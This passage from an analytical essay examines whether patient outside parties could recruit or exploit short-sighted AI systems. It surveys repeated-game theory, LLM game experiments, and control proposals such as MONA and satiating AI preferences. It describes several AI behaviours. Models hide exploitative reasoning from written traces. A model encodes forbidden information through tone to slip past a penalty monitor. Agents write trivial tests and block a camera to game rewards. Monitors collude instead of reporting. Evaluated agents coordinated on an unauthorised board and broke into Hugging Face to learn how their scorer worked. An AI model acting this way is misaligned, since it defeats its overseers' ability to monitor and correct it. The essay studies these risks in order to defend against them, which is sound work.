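A strictly myopic system gives no weight to a reward that arrives after its episode ends. A recruiter can't motivate it with a share of the eventual winnings, and the argument about pleasing whoever ends up in power doesn't apply to it. The recruiter has to reward it within each episode. If a plan needs a thousand separate tasks, each in its own episode, the recruiter has to reach the system and give it a small reward a thousand times.

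This defence depends on exactly what the system wants. A system that wants a high score for its current action, no matter when the score is recorded, could care about a score that the recruiter enters years later. Redwood Research thinks such a system might behave like a schemer in practice. It also mentions a speculative case in which even a myopic system helps the recruiter, because it suspects it is in a simulation run by a future AI that rewards cooperation before the episode ends.

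A second obstacle is that the system may report the recruiter. An instance that cares only about its own reward has no loyalty to the recruiter or to other instances, so if developers reward reports, the recruiter has to offer a higher expected reward. Suppose a report earns 0.5 for certain and the recruiter promises 1. The system will then cooperate only if it thinks the recruiter is more than 50% likely to deliver, whereas 1% was enough before. If reporting earns the maximum score, the recruiter cannot offer more.

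Developers can reward a report only if they can recognise what it describes. Redwood Research expects reward-seeking monitors to stop reporting once attacks become too subtle for developers to identify even when they look carefully. A plan can also be divided into steps that each look harmless. And a system that wants to stay in use might not report another instance's misconduct, for fear that developers would withdraw both.

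Developers can also reduce what a recruiter has to offer. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers satisfy wants like these themselves, as long as they don't catch the system behaving dangerously and satisfying the wants doesn't make it less useful or more ambitious. A recruiter can then offer only the difference between what the system already expects and the most it could get. If the maximum score is 1, a system that expects 0.4 on a hard task could gain 0.6 from someone who guarantees success. A system that already expects 1 could gain nothing by accepting and might lose its score if developers caught it.

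Dal Bó's analysis gives some support to this idea, because costless capture disappears when a second party also makes offers. But he adds that costless capture can survive if entering the contest costs the second party even a little. The developers also have to know which decisions others are trying to influence. The company in the supplier example could easily have outbid the supplier by scoring the tie-in at zero, but it didn't know about the supplier's offer.

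The last obstacle is that fitness-seekers are often easy to catch. Redwood Research points out that a system whose only chance is the current task can't wait for a safe moment, and that it may not care what happens if developers find out later. A long plan gives developers many chances to notice something. If each of 50 steps independently has a 5% chance of attracting attention, the chance that none does is about 8%.

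Noticing misconduct doesn't always stop it. Redwood Research says that developers already see signs of this kind of behaviour, and worries that no single case will be serious enough to make them much more cautious. Training against the misconduct they catch may also favour systems with longer-term aims, which have a reason to hide it. Such systems would be harder to catch, and a recruiter could offer them rewards that arrive years later.

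## How people and language models behave against patient opponents

The case that far-sighted parties could recruit AI systems rests mostly on theory. Economists have tested the reputation models on people since the 1980s, but few experiments have matched a language model with an opponent that plans across many rounds. In most studies, language models play repeated games with copies of themselves, other models or simple programs.

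### Borrowers, chain stores and car inspectors

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested Kreps and Wilson's reasoning with a lending game. A borrower met eight lenders in turn, and each lender knew how the borrower had treated the earlier ones. A lender earned 10 by keeping the money and 40 if the borrower repaid a loan, and lost 100 if the borrower defaulted. Most borrowers earned 150 by defaulting and 60 by repaying. About one in three earned more by repaying, and only the borrower knew which kind he was.

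A lender should lend if the probability of repayment, p, is above 110/140, or about 79%, because the expected payoff from lending, 40p − 100(1 − p), is then above the 10 earned by not lending. Working back from the last loan, as in the chain-store game, shows that the nth lender from the end should lend if the borrower's reputation is above 0.79ⁿ. With a starting reputation of one third, the first four lenders should all lend, and borrowers who gain from defaulting should begin to default some of the time at the fourth loan.

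People behaved roughly like this. Assuming that lenders saw a further 17% chance that a borrower with a reason to default would repay anyway, which Camerer and Weigelt called a homemade prior, improved the fit. This would raise the borrower's starting reputation to about 45% and increase the number of lenders who lend for certain from four to five. The reputation theorems need short-run players who begin with some doubt about the long-run player, and people seem to have some beyond what the experiment gives them.

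Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) ran the chain-store game as a laboratory experiment in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*. Earlier experiments had struggled to produce predatory pricing, but in this one incumbents fought early entrants even when accepting entry would have earned them more in that market.

Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret, because nobody controls what customers believe. Hubbard (2002) studied vehicle emissions inspections in California in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* and found that motorists were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. So repeat business rewards inspectors for passing cars, which is what motorists want, while the state, which requires the test, wants accurate results. An inspector who passes cars to keep customers resembles the good mechanic who performs an unnecessary tune-up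 to keep hers, except that here the harm falls on people who breathe the air.

### Working out who the opponent is

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, had a mid-sized DeepSeek reasoning model play 250 games of the prisoner's dilemma, each 30 rounds long, against five simple programs. They showed the model the previous ten rounds, told it that the game had a 70% chance of continuing after each round, and asked it to serve its long-run interest. The payoffs were the same as Press and Dyson's, with 5 for a lone cheater and 0 for its victim.

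Against a program that always cooperated, the model's average probability of cheating rose from 0.60 in the first ten rounds to 0.98 in the last ten, as the program's strategy became clear. In one game the model cooperated for seven rounds and cheated in the remaining 23. Theory predicts this, because a record of unconditional cooperation gives the other player no reason to cooperate.

Tit-for-tat, which copies the model's previous move, should have been different. Cooperating throughout earns 3 a round, while cheating for good earns 5 once and 1 afterwards, a discounted average of

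0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2

Even after both sides have started cheating, one round of cooperation brings the program back to cooperating, for an average payoff of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 instead of 1. But the model's probability of cheating rose from 0.55 to 0.73 over the game. As mutual cheating filled the ten rounds it could see, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a program that always cheats. The restaurant's suspicious regular had the same difficulty, because a record of recent play can't show how the other side would respond to a move that hasn't been made lately.

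Reasoning at length lowered the probability that the model would choose the best action against tit-for-tat from 0.71 to 0.35. In 94.6% of the rounds where it ended with the wrong idea of the opponent, the right idea had appeared earlier in its reasoning.

The written reasoning also left things out. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a technique that translates a model's internal activity into the words it is close to producing. In 74% of rounds, they found words such as "exploit" that never appeared in the text. A developer who checked the written reasoning for signs that someone was taking advantage of the system would often find none.

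These results all come from one model playing opponents that never adapted to it. A patient opponent would choose its record of play based on the model's habits.

### Believing what other models announce

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five language-model agents play one of six games for ten rounds, in 126 combinations of game, model and seating. In each round the agents planned privately, publicly announced what they would do, and then acted. Each agent then rated how much it trusted the others, and it saw its own ratings in the next round.

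The gaps were largest in the diner's dilemma, where five diners split a bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. Each diner earns more from the expensive meal whatever the others order, but all earn 3 if everyone orders cheap and only 2 if everyone orders expensive. The table shows the results when one copy of Meta's Llama-4-Maverick played with four copies of another company's model.

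| Llama's company | Llama's average, announcing first | Others' average | Llama's average, announcing last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 | 0.23 |
| Four copies of Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 2.62 | −0.10 |

Llama could have guaranteed itself at least 2 a round by ordering the expensive meal every time, but it ended far below that. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to how the models treat announcements. When the others announced cheap meals, Llama ordered a cheap one, and the others then ordered expensive ones. Announcing last gave Llama more announcements to act on and increased its losses.

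The gap opened in the first round and lasted for all ten. The other models played the action that was best in each round, so patience and reputation were not involved. The result also shows that the theoretical floor protects a player only if it best-responds, which a current model may not do.

Announcements meant different things in different groups. Five copies of Llama broke their word in 98.4% of cases but still averaged a payoff of 2.99, because they announced expensive meals and ordered cheap ones. Five copies of GPT-5.2 broke theirs almost as often and earned exactly 2. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both began by announcing cheap meals and ordering expensive ones about 90% of the time. By the fourth round they were announcing expensive meals truthfully. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but their payoffs stayed at 2, because a diner's best order in this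 game doesn't depend on what the others order.

The gaps were at most 0.45 in the public goods game and were also small in the remaining games, so this weakness is specific to particular pairings and payoffs.

### A horizon set by the prompt

A short-run player's discount factor is part of its definition, but a language model's may be set by a line in its instructions. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. In their two-player version, a bidder's payoff is twice its share of the total bids, minus its own bid.

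In the one-shot equilibrium, both bidders bid 0.5 and each earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the prize and earns 0.9. But a bidder who expects the other to bid 0.1 can earn the most this round, about 1.21, by bidding about 0.35.

When the prompt told agents to maximise only their current-round payoff, they converged on the one-shot equilibrium. Another prompt told agents to maximise their total payoff over ten rounds, stated that everyone gains if all bids fall together, and suggested punishing anyone who took advantage. These agents lowered their bids until they were close to the best joint outcome. In one game, an agent that had bid 0.1 against the other's 0.2 calculated that it was earning 0.566, up from 0.5, and held its bid to encourage the other agent to lower its own.

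When the prompt specified no horizon, agents wavered between short-sighted and far-sighted play, in ways that depended heavily on the model. Yao and colleagues report few numbers, and their cooperative prompt nearly dictates the strategy. But their results suggest that whoever writes the prompt can decide whether a model behaves as a short-run player, at least in a small game. That includes a user, and possibly an opponent who can get text into the prompt.

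A model's behavior also depends on how it reasons. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, gave the same model, Qwen 3.5-27B, two ways of choosing. Under the myopic rule, the model predicts the opponent's next move and plays the best reply. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had proposed this rule in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, which also found that GPT-4 cheats for the rest of a game after its opponent cheats once. Under the forward-looking rule, the model guesses the opponent's overall strategy, simulates how several strategies of its own would fare against it, and then chooses one.

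Two copies of the model, both using the same rule, played each of five games for at least 200 rounds. The prompt described a cooperative arrangement and said the opponent was likely to follow it. The table shows how often play matched that arrangement near the end.

| Rule | Payoffs stated in the prompt | Payoffs learned from noisy experience |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply to the next move | 0% in every game | 0% to 15% |
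| Look ahead | 99.5% to 100% | 73% to 79% |

Kang also proves that players using the myopic rule settle close to an equilibrium of the single-round game, under conditions that let them learn to predict each other. This is consistent with the constraint Fudenberg and colleagues placed on short-run players.

But Kang's test paired myopic players with each other, whereas the theorems pair them with patient ones. The difference matters in the game where a seller chooses quality and a buyer decides whether to buy. The buyer earns 3 from a good product, −1 from a bad one and 0 by staying away, so even a fully myopic buyer should buy if good quality is more than 25% likely. She would buy every day from a patient, honest seller, but the seller in Kang's test was myopic, and a myopic seller always prefers to cut quality. The 0% therefore doesn't measure how a myopic model would fare with a far-sighted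 partner, which is the case that matters for recruitment.

### Tournaments and final rounds

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*) entered models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments alongside ten classic programs. After every phase, strategies with higher scores gained copies and weaker ones lost them. The models knew the chance that a match would end after each round. With the tournaments' payoffs, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, where δ is the chance that the match continues. This requires the chance of ending to be at most 50%.

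| Chance of ending after each round | gpt-4o-mini cooperated | gemini-2.5-flash cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.6% | 85.2% |
| 25% | 87.1% | 76.8% |
| 75% | 95.7% | 2.2% |

Google's model responded to the shorter horizon as theory predicts, and OpenAI's changed in the opposite direction. In the 75% tournament, both copies of gpt-4o-mini had disappeared by the third phase, while Google's model grew from 2 of the 24 places to 16. Their average scores were close, at 2.17 and 2.21 per move, but selection was strong enough for this small difference to eliminate gpt-4o-mini. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each setting once. Matches in this tournament also lasted only 1.3 rounds on average, which gave players little chance to build a reputation.

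Models also behave differently depending on whether they know when a game will end. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, ran ten-round games with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, and found that the models tended to cheat more towards the end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), the prompt didn't tell models that a game would last 15 rounds, and they cooperated between 89% and 95% of the time through the final round. An earlier version of that paper counted this as a failure to reason backwards from the end, but the current version withdraws the criticism because the models didn't know when the game would end.

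Models don't seem to be myopic by default, since short-run players would have cheated throughout. But they may cooperate out of habit instead of foresight. Huynh and colleagues multiplied all payoffs by 0.1 or by 10, which leaves every best response unchanged, and cooperation still changed with the stakes. Playing in Vietnamese instead of English sometimes changed behaviour as much as switching to a different model.

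### Opponents that plan across rounds

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, come closest to testing a model against a far-sighted exploiter. They used ordinary reinforcement learning to train open models to maximise their total reward over several rounds of a game. All of these models became greedy in the prisoner's dilemma and in two games about dividing items. The researchers then trained greedy agents against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which stayed fixed and used little reasoning. It cooperated too readily, and the agents learned to exploit it. The agents were in the same position as someone who can try many offers on a model that forgets each one.

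Piche and colleagues also tried training that accounts for the other player. Updates strengthen actions that help the partner when the agent has recently done better than usual, and actions that hurt the partner when it has done worse. The agent learns to reciprocate, and a fixed copy of it withstood a greedy agent that trained against it. The method requires both players' rewards, but only during training.

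Garcia Segura and colleagues report that their shaping agent, which pushed a learner's payoff down to 0.1 a round in the prisoner's dilemma, also succeeded in matching pennies, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. The agent's only inputs were the last round and a running count of how often each outcome had occurred.

Some models do show low regret. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) gave models complete feedback after every round, including what each alternative would have earned. Their total regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds in a large share of the sequences and games tested. Deng and colleagues' results imply that this would not stop a patient opponent from steering the models, and that only low swap regret would limit the opponent's gains in every game.

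None of these experiments reproduces the setting of the reputation theorems, in which a patient party deals with a series of short-run models that can read its record and suspect it might be committed to a fixed strategy. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of social behaviour, includes a promising start, a task in which a lender offers loans over eight episodes to a borrower who can repay or default. To match Camerer and Weigelt's design, the task would need a different lender in each episode and a borrower whose type the lenders don't know.

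### Do language models have a discount factor?

Researchers have also asked models directly about time, usually by offering a smaller payment soon or a larger one later. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) assumes that a model multiplies each payment by a weight that depends on its delay and picks the larger product. A fully myopic system would take the earlier payment however large the later one was.

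Estimating such a weight requires consistent answers from the model. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied the premium for waiting and the delay, with payments of up to about $85. A consistent model should choose to wait more often as the premium grows and less often as the delay grows. Most models didn't follow this pattern, including several that reason before answering.

Another difficulty is that a model's choices between payments don't necessarily show how much weight it gives to its own later reward when it acts, which is the quantity the theory needs. In a sample answer in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), the model preferred 17 cents in one week to 20 cents in four weeks, but chose to wait when the earlier payment was cut to 16 cents. If it applied that rate consistently, it would value a payment a year away at between 2% and 6% of its face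 value. Asked why it had switched, it cited how people balance time and value. It may have been imitating human impatience, and it had no use for the money.

### A shop and a break-in

In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how staff talked it into handing out discount codes, and how it let others use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some items, including a tungsten cube. The business began with $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

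The shop was the long-run player, serving the same customers week after week, so it had good reason to protect its prices. When an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for the staff discount, the agent running the shop announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. If the agent had been able to commit to its prices, customers would have had less reason to haggle. They could get discounts by asking nicely, without a long-term plan. In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and made the agent check costs before quoting a price, and most of the losses stopped.

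A much more serious incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation of the agents' cyber skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than stealing the answers.

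That motive doesn't require a far-sighted recruiter. Any agent that wanted a high score on its current task would have its own reason to learn how the scorer worked, so all such agents could join in without serving someone else's long-term plan. In Redwood Research's terms, this looks more like fitness-seeking than scheming, although a schemer that wanted to be selected would also want to know how the scoring worked.

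The messages are harder to explain. An agent that cares only about its own score has no reason to help others unless it expects something useful back before its task ends. The agents may have expected that, or reasoned that if they shared, copies of themselves would too, or carried over a habit of teamwork from training. We can't tell from the number of participants which explanation is right, or whether the other 500 or so declined to take part or never had the chance.

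There was no recruiter, but the board gave the agents much of what one would need. A single agent with a longer plan could have used it to send an offer to hundreds of others and see which of them reported back.

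## What could make a myopic system harder to steer

A recruiter using a message board like that one would depend on agents changing their behaviour in response to its offers. Low swap regret limits what a patient player can take from a learner, and a short memory makes some threats pointless. Neither helps a system with fixed weights that takes the best current offer, so its developers have to change how it responds to offers or how much it values them.

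### Refusing whatever the offer

The purchasing system that declines any contract longer than a year is a commitment type, so no discount, promise or good record changes its answer. As a result, the company misses some good contracts. Suppose one long contract in five would be worth 4 to the company, the other four would each cost it 3, and an ordinary quote is worth 1.

| How the company chooses | Average payoff |
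|---|---|
| Accepts every long contract | −1.6 |
| Refuses every long contract and takes the ordinary quote | 1 |
| Judges each contract correctly | 1.6 |

The rule costs the company 0.6 per offer compared with perfect judgement, but it beats accepting everything unless more than about 57% of long contracts are good.

A rule also covers only the acts its author thought of. The supplier could offer an eleven-month contract that renews automatically, or a cheap machine that takes only the supplier's own parts. The company can extend the rule, but the supplier can keep testing new versions on a model that keeps no record of earlier attempts.

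Redwood Research recommends training AI systems to hold deontological constraints (rules that apply whatever the consequences) against developing power-seeking values. But training can teach a system to get around a rule instead of following it. Farquhar and colleagues had a language model rewrite invented loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decide on each one from the rewritten text alone. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time.

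After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model hardly ever triggered the penalty, yet it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, and an otherwise identical English teacher as having very little disposable income. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, its score dropped sharply.

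### Borrowing an overseer's foresight

Farquhar and colleagues also trained the model with their own method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the loan decision also strengthens the summary that led to it, so the model learns to write summaries that help it cheat later. MONA rewards each action only with

reward = immediate reward + overseer's estimate of the action's later usefulness

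The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. In the loan experiment, the penalty for mentioning nationality served as a crude estimate, and both methods used the same scoring. The MONA model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationalities did not affect it.

The paper proves that a system trained this way has an incentive to influence only its current state, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. Ordinary training also gives it an incentive to influence every later state and reward in the episode.

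In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. The MONA model earned less reward in training, but its code did better on hidden tests.

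The third experiment used a small board on which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent can get more reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used the original researchers' released data to confirm the results, then replaced the perfect overseer with one that learned from examples.

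| Training method | Agent blocked the camera | Agent did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row comes from the best of Heath's runs with a learned overseer, which used 1,536 training steps instead of about a million. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. We therefore can't tell from this result whether a learned overseer keeps the agent honest or just teaches it very little.

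Even with a good overseer, a system trained with MONA can't learn a good plan whose value the overseer doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most cheating in other ways.

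### Persuading the overseer

MONA stops a system from learning its own multi-step tricks. But in the supplier example, the multi-step plan is the supplier's, and the system only signs once. Myopic training doesn't prevent this, so the company's only protection is the overseer's estimate.

The contract that ties the company to the supplier gives a discount of 2 now and costs the company 5 later. An overseer who foresees this deducts 5, so signing scores −3 and the system takes the ordinary quote, which scores 1. An overseer who thinks the loss has probability p deducts 5p, and the system signs if

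2 − 5p > 1

which means p is below 20%. The supplier can also raise the discount. If the overseer thinks the loss is 50% likely, any discount above 3.5 is enough. If the supplier later gains everything the company loses, it still makes a profit of almost 1.5. It gives up only if the overseer thinks the loss is at least 80% likely.

The supplier would like to lower p by building a good record, but this is harder to do with an overseer than with a myopic system. An overseer who looks ahead, like the restaurant's suspicious regular, wants to know how the supplier will behave once the company can't leave, and good behaviour before then doesn't reveal that.

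However, the system now has a reason to help the supplier, because it gains from the overseer's approval. It might pass on the supplier's brochure and leave out the page about price rises. Farquhar and colleagues allow a system to explain its action before the overseer judges it, but they warn that this makes cheating within a single step more likely. An overseer who gets information about suppliers from another source is harder to fool.

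Judging actions by their results instead of by a prediction can bring the problem back. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model finished each application, and its result served as the approval. The model being trained went back to hiding nationality in its tone, because the frozen copy picked up the hint. An overseer who judged suppliers by how recent contracts had turned out would make a similar mistake, since the discounts arrive before the losses.

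### A long-lived body behind short-lived members

The overseer does for the system roughly what firms, trade associations and regulators do for people who deal with a patient party only once. In the chain-store game with 20 towns, an association of rivals could promise slightly more than ½ to any rival that enters and faces a price war. Even a rival that cared only about its own town would then do better by entering than by staying out, whatever the store did, provided the money arrived immediately.

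The association must be ready to pay for many price wars. Suppose it would give up after m of them and all later rivals would then stay out. A weak store that starts fighting loses m in total and then earns 2 in each remaining town, so it fights if

2 × (20 − m) > m

which means m is 13 or less. If the store knows that the association will pay for 14 wars, a weak store never fights. The association needs a reserve of just over 7, which it spends only if the store turns out to be strong. With a 1% chance of that, the rivals can expect 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 7 = 9.83 between them, compared with at most 3 when each decides alone.

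A price war would make the association think the store was strong and want to stop paying, so a weak store that expected this would fight. The association therefore has to commit in advance to keep paying, or have managers who care about its reputation.

A manager in her last year before retirement has little to lose by letting the policy lapse. *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (Jacques Crémer, 1986) and *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (Michihiro Kandori, 1992) study how cooperation can survive when members' careers overlap.

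For example, suppose an office has ten staff, and each year one retires and one joins. Anyone who works gives up 3 and provides a benefit of 1 to each of the ten, including herself, so in a single year nobody would work. Now suppose everyone except the person about to retire is expected to work, and all work stops for good if anyone else shirks. Someone with one year left after this one would gain 2 by shirking now but lose 9 next year, when her nine colleagues would otherwise have worked. Nine of the ten therefore work every year, for as long as the office exists. If all ten retired together, nobody would work in the last year or, by backward induction, in any year before it.

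The arrangement requires each person to have a discount factor of at least ¼. AI systems that care only about their current task can benefit from such a body but can't run it, so the people who run the company have to supply the foresight.

### Why a small subsidy makes the store fight more

A government could instead pay rivals to enter, but *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* shows that a subsidy too small to end the fighting increases it.

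To see why, suppose the store sets its prices at the same moment as the rival decides whether to enter. Low prices cost the store 1 in either case. It earns 3 with normal prices and 2 with low prices if the rival stays out, and 0 or −1 if the rival enters. The rival earns ½ by entering against normal prices and −½ against low prices, plus a subsidy s. She stays out only if the chance of low prices is at least

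f = ½ + s

A patient store can count on a payoff of about 2, because it could imitate a type that always sets low prices. In the equilibrium with the fewest low prices, the store sets low prices with probability f in a share q of towns, where rivals stay out, and normal prices in the rest, where rivals enter. The store earns 3 − f in each town of the first kind and 0 in each of the others, so q must be at least 2/(3 − f), and the overall share of low prices is at least 2f/(3 − f).

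| Subsidy | Chance of low prices needed to keep a rival out | Least share of towns with low prices | Rivals' average payoff in that case, with subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 67% | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 90% | 86% | 0.04 |
| Above 0.5 | Nothing keeps her out | 0% | Above 1 |

A small government subsidy makes rivals harder to scare off, but scaring them off is still worthwhile for the store, so it sets low prices more often. The rivals end up slightly worse off, even with the subsidy.

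Half-measures don't always backfire like this. A supplier facing a partial penalty has to offer a bigger discount, and the company keeps that discount. Developers who change a system's payoffs therefore need to know whether the other party will respond by offering more or by threatening more.

### Satisfying a system that wants little

Redwood Research compares its proposal to meet wants that are easy to satisfy with how societies treat hunger. A hungry person may steal, but wanting food is compatible with being a good person, so stable societies try to make sure people can eat without stealing.

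Developers would first look for a payment that the system values as highly as, say, a 99% chance of the cheap thing it wants most. Once they pay this reliably, a system with no other bad motives should try to seize control only if its chance of success is above

0.99 × (its confidence that the developers will pay)

If the system were fully confident that the developers would pay, it would need to be 99% sure of success. If it thought they were only 60% likely to pay, a 60% chance of success would be enough.

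Redwood Research tried an early form of the procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Redwood offered the model a choice between a $50 charity donation, with $5 more for good work, and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model reluctantly chose the donation in one of two attempts and refused to choose in the other. Both times it doubted that it had preferences of the relevant kind. It may have been right, or it may have thought that admitting to such preferences would look bad.

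The payment makes risky offers from outsiders less attractive, but it may not stop the purchasing system from signing the supplier's contract. Suppose the company gives the system 0.99 for every decision and adds a small bonus for discounts. The contract still earns the larger bonus, and a system that cares only about its score will sign even if the difference is only 0.001. Redwood Research acknowledges that, in theory, a pure reward-seeker would still try as hard as ever to raise its score. It suggests dropping the bonus where developers trust the system's other motives, so that the system acts on them instead.

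If the remaining motives are bad, the payment can make things worse. In Redwood Research's example, a system's motives are 90% cheaply satisfied and 10% ambitious in a harmful way. Once developers satisfy the 90%, the harmful ambition drives what the system does, although it could still lose its payment. *Can the AI be satisfied*, from If Anyone Builds It, objects that a mixture of wants is insatiable if even one of them is. Someone with plenty of oxygen may still want to keep improving the world. This is a strong objection to satisfaction as a permanent solution, and Redwood Research agrees that satisfaction would not restrain a vastly superhuman system. Its proposal is mainly for earlier systems that can't yet take control.

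A satisfied system may also put in less effort. Developers could train it to work harder, but it might then care more about success and less about losing the payment.

### Listening only to the developers

Redwood Research also suggests training systems to respond only to incentives from their developers. In one version, developers train several copies in situations that look identical, with rewards designed by different people, and release only the copy trained on the developers' own reward. Developers could also reject outputs whose written reasoning considers what an outsider might offer. But when DeepSeek's model played the prisoner's dilemma, it often left such considerations out of its written reasoning, so this check would miss some cases.

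An insider could undo the training by giving the model a hidden loyalty. *secret loyalties likely raise remote influenceability* argues that doing this to a reward-seeking model probably makes it more responsive to distant parties who can raise its reward. Removing the loyalty later may not reverse this.

Even perfect training of this kind wouldn't protect the company from its supplier, because the purchasing system already responds only to its developers' incentive.

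### Giving the system a longer horizon

Longer-term goals would give the system its own reason to reject the supplier's contract. An agent won't press the harmful button if it weights the next episode more than a tenth as much as the current one, and a voter who cares about a loss of 10 next year won't sell a decisive vote for a penny.

But a longer horizon helps only if it reaches as far as the opponent's plan. If a system looks ten rounds ahead, the supplier can write a contract whose price rises start in the eleventh. If the supplier's discount factor is 0.99, waiting ten extra rounds reduces the value of those price rises by only about 10%. A slightly longer horizon therefore offers little protection against a very patient party that knows the system's horizon.

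A system that cared about the company's position years from now would refuse the contract. But if its goals were slightly wrong, it would also have a reason to behave well until it could safely act on them. Redwood Research considers such schemers more dangerous than fitness-seekers because they can share one ambitious goal across all copies and wait without giving warning. On Farquhar and colleagues' small board, agents that planned too few steps ahead could fail the task, while those that planned too many learned to block the camera. Agents had to plan further ahead to do the task well when the overseer's estimates were less accurate.

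Myopic systems are easier to exploit, but their developers have a better chance of finding mistakes. The supplier's contract eventually shows up in the company's accounts, and the company can then change the score. A far-sighted system with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the evidence and resist correction. This favours keeping the system's horizon short and leaving long-term judgement to an overseer, with firm rules against the few acts the company could never reverse.

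That arrangement depends on steps small enough for the overseer to judge. The overseer can probably judge whether to sign a supply contract, but perhaps not whether to approve a new design for the company's own AI systems. Farquhar and colleagues expect that steps may have to become very short for systems far more capable than people.
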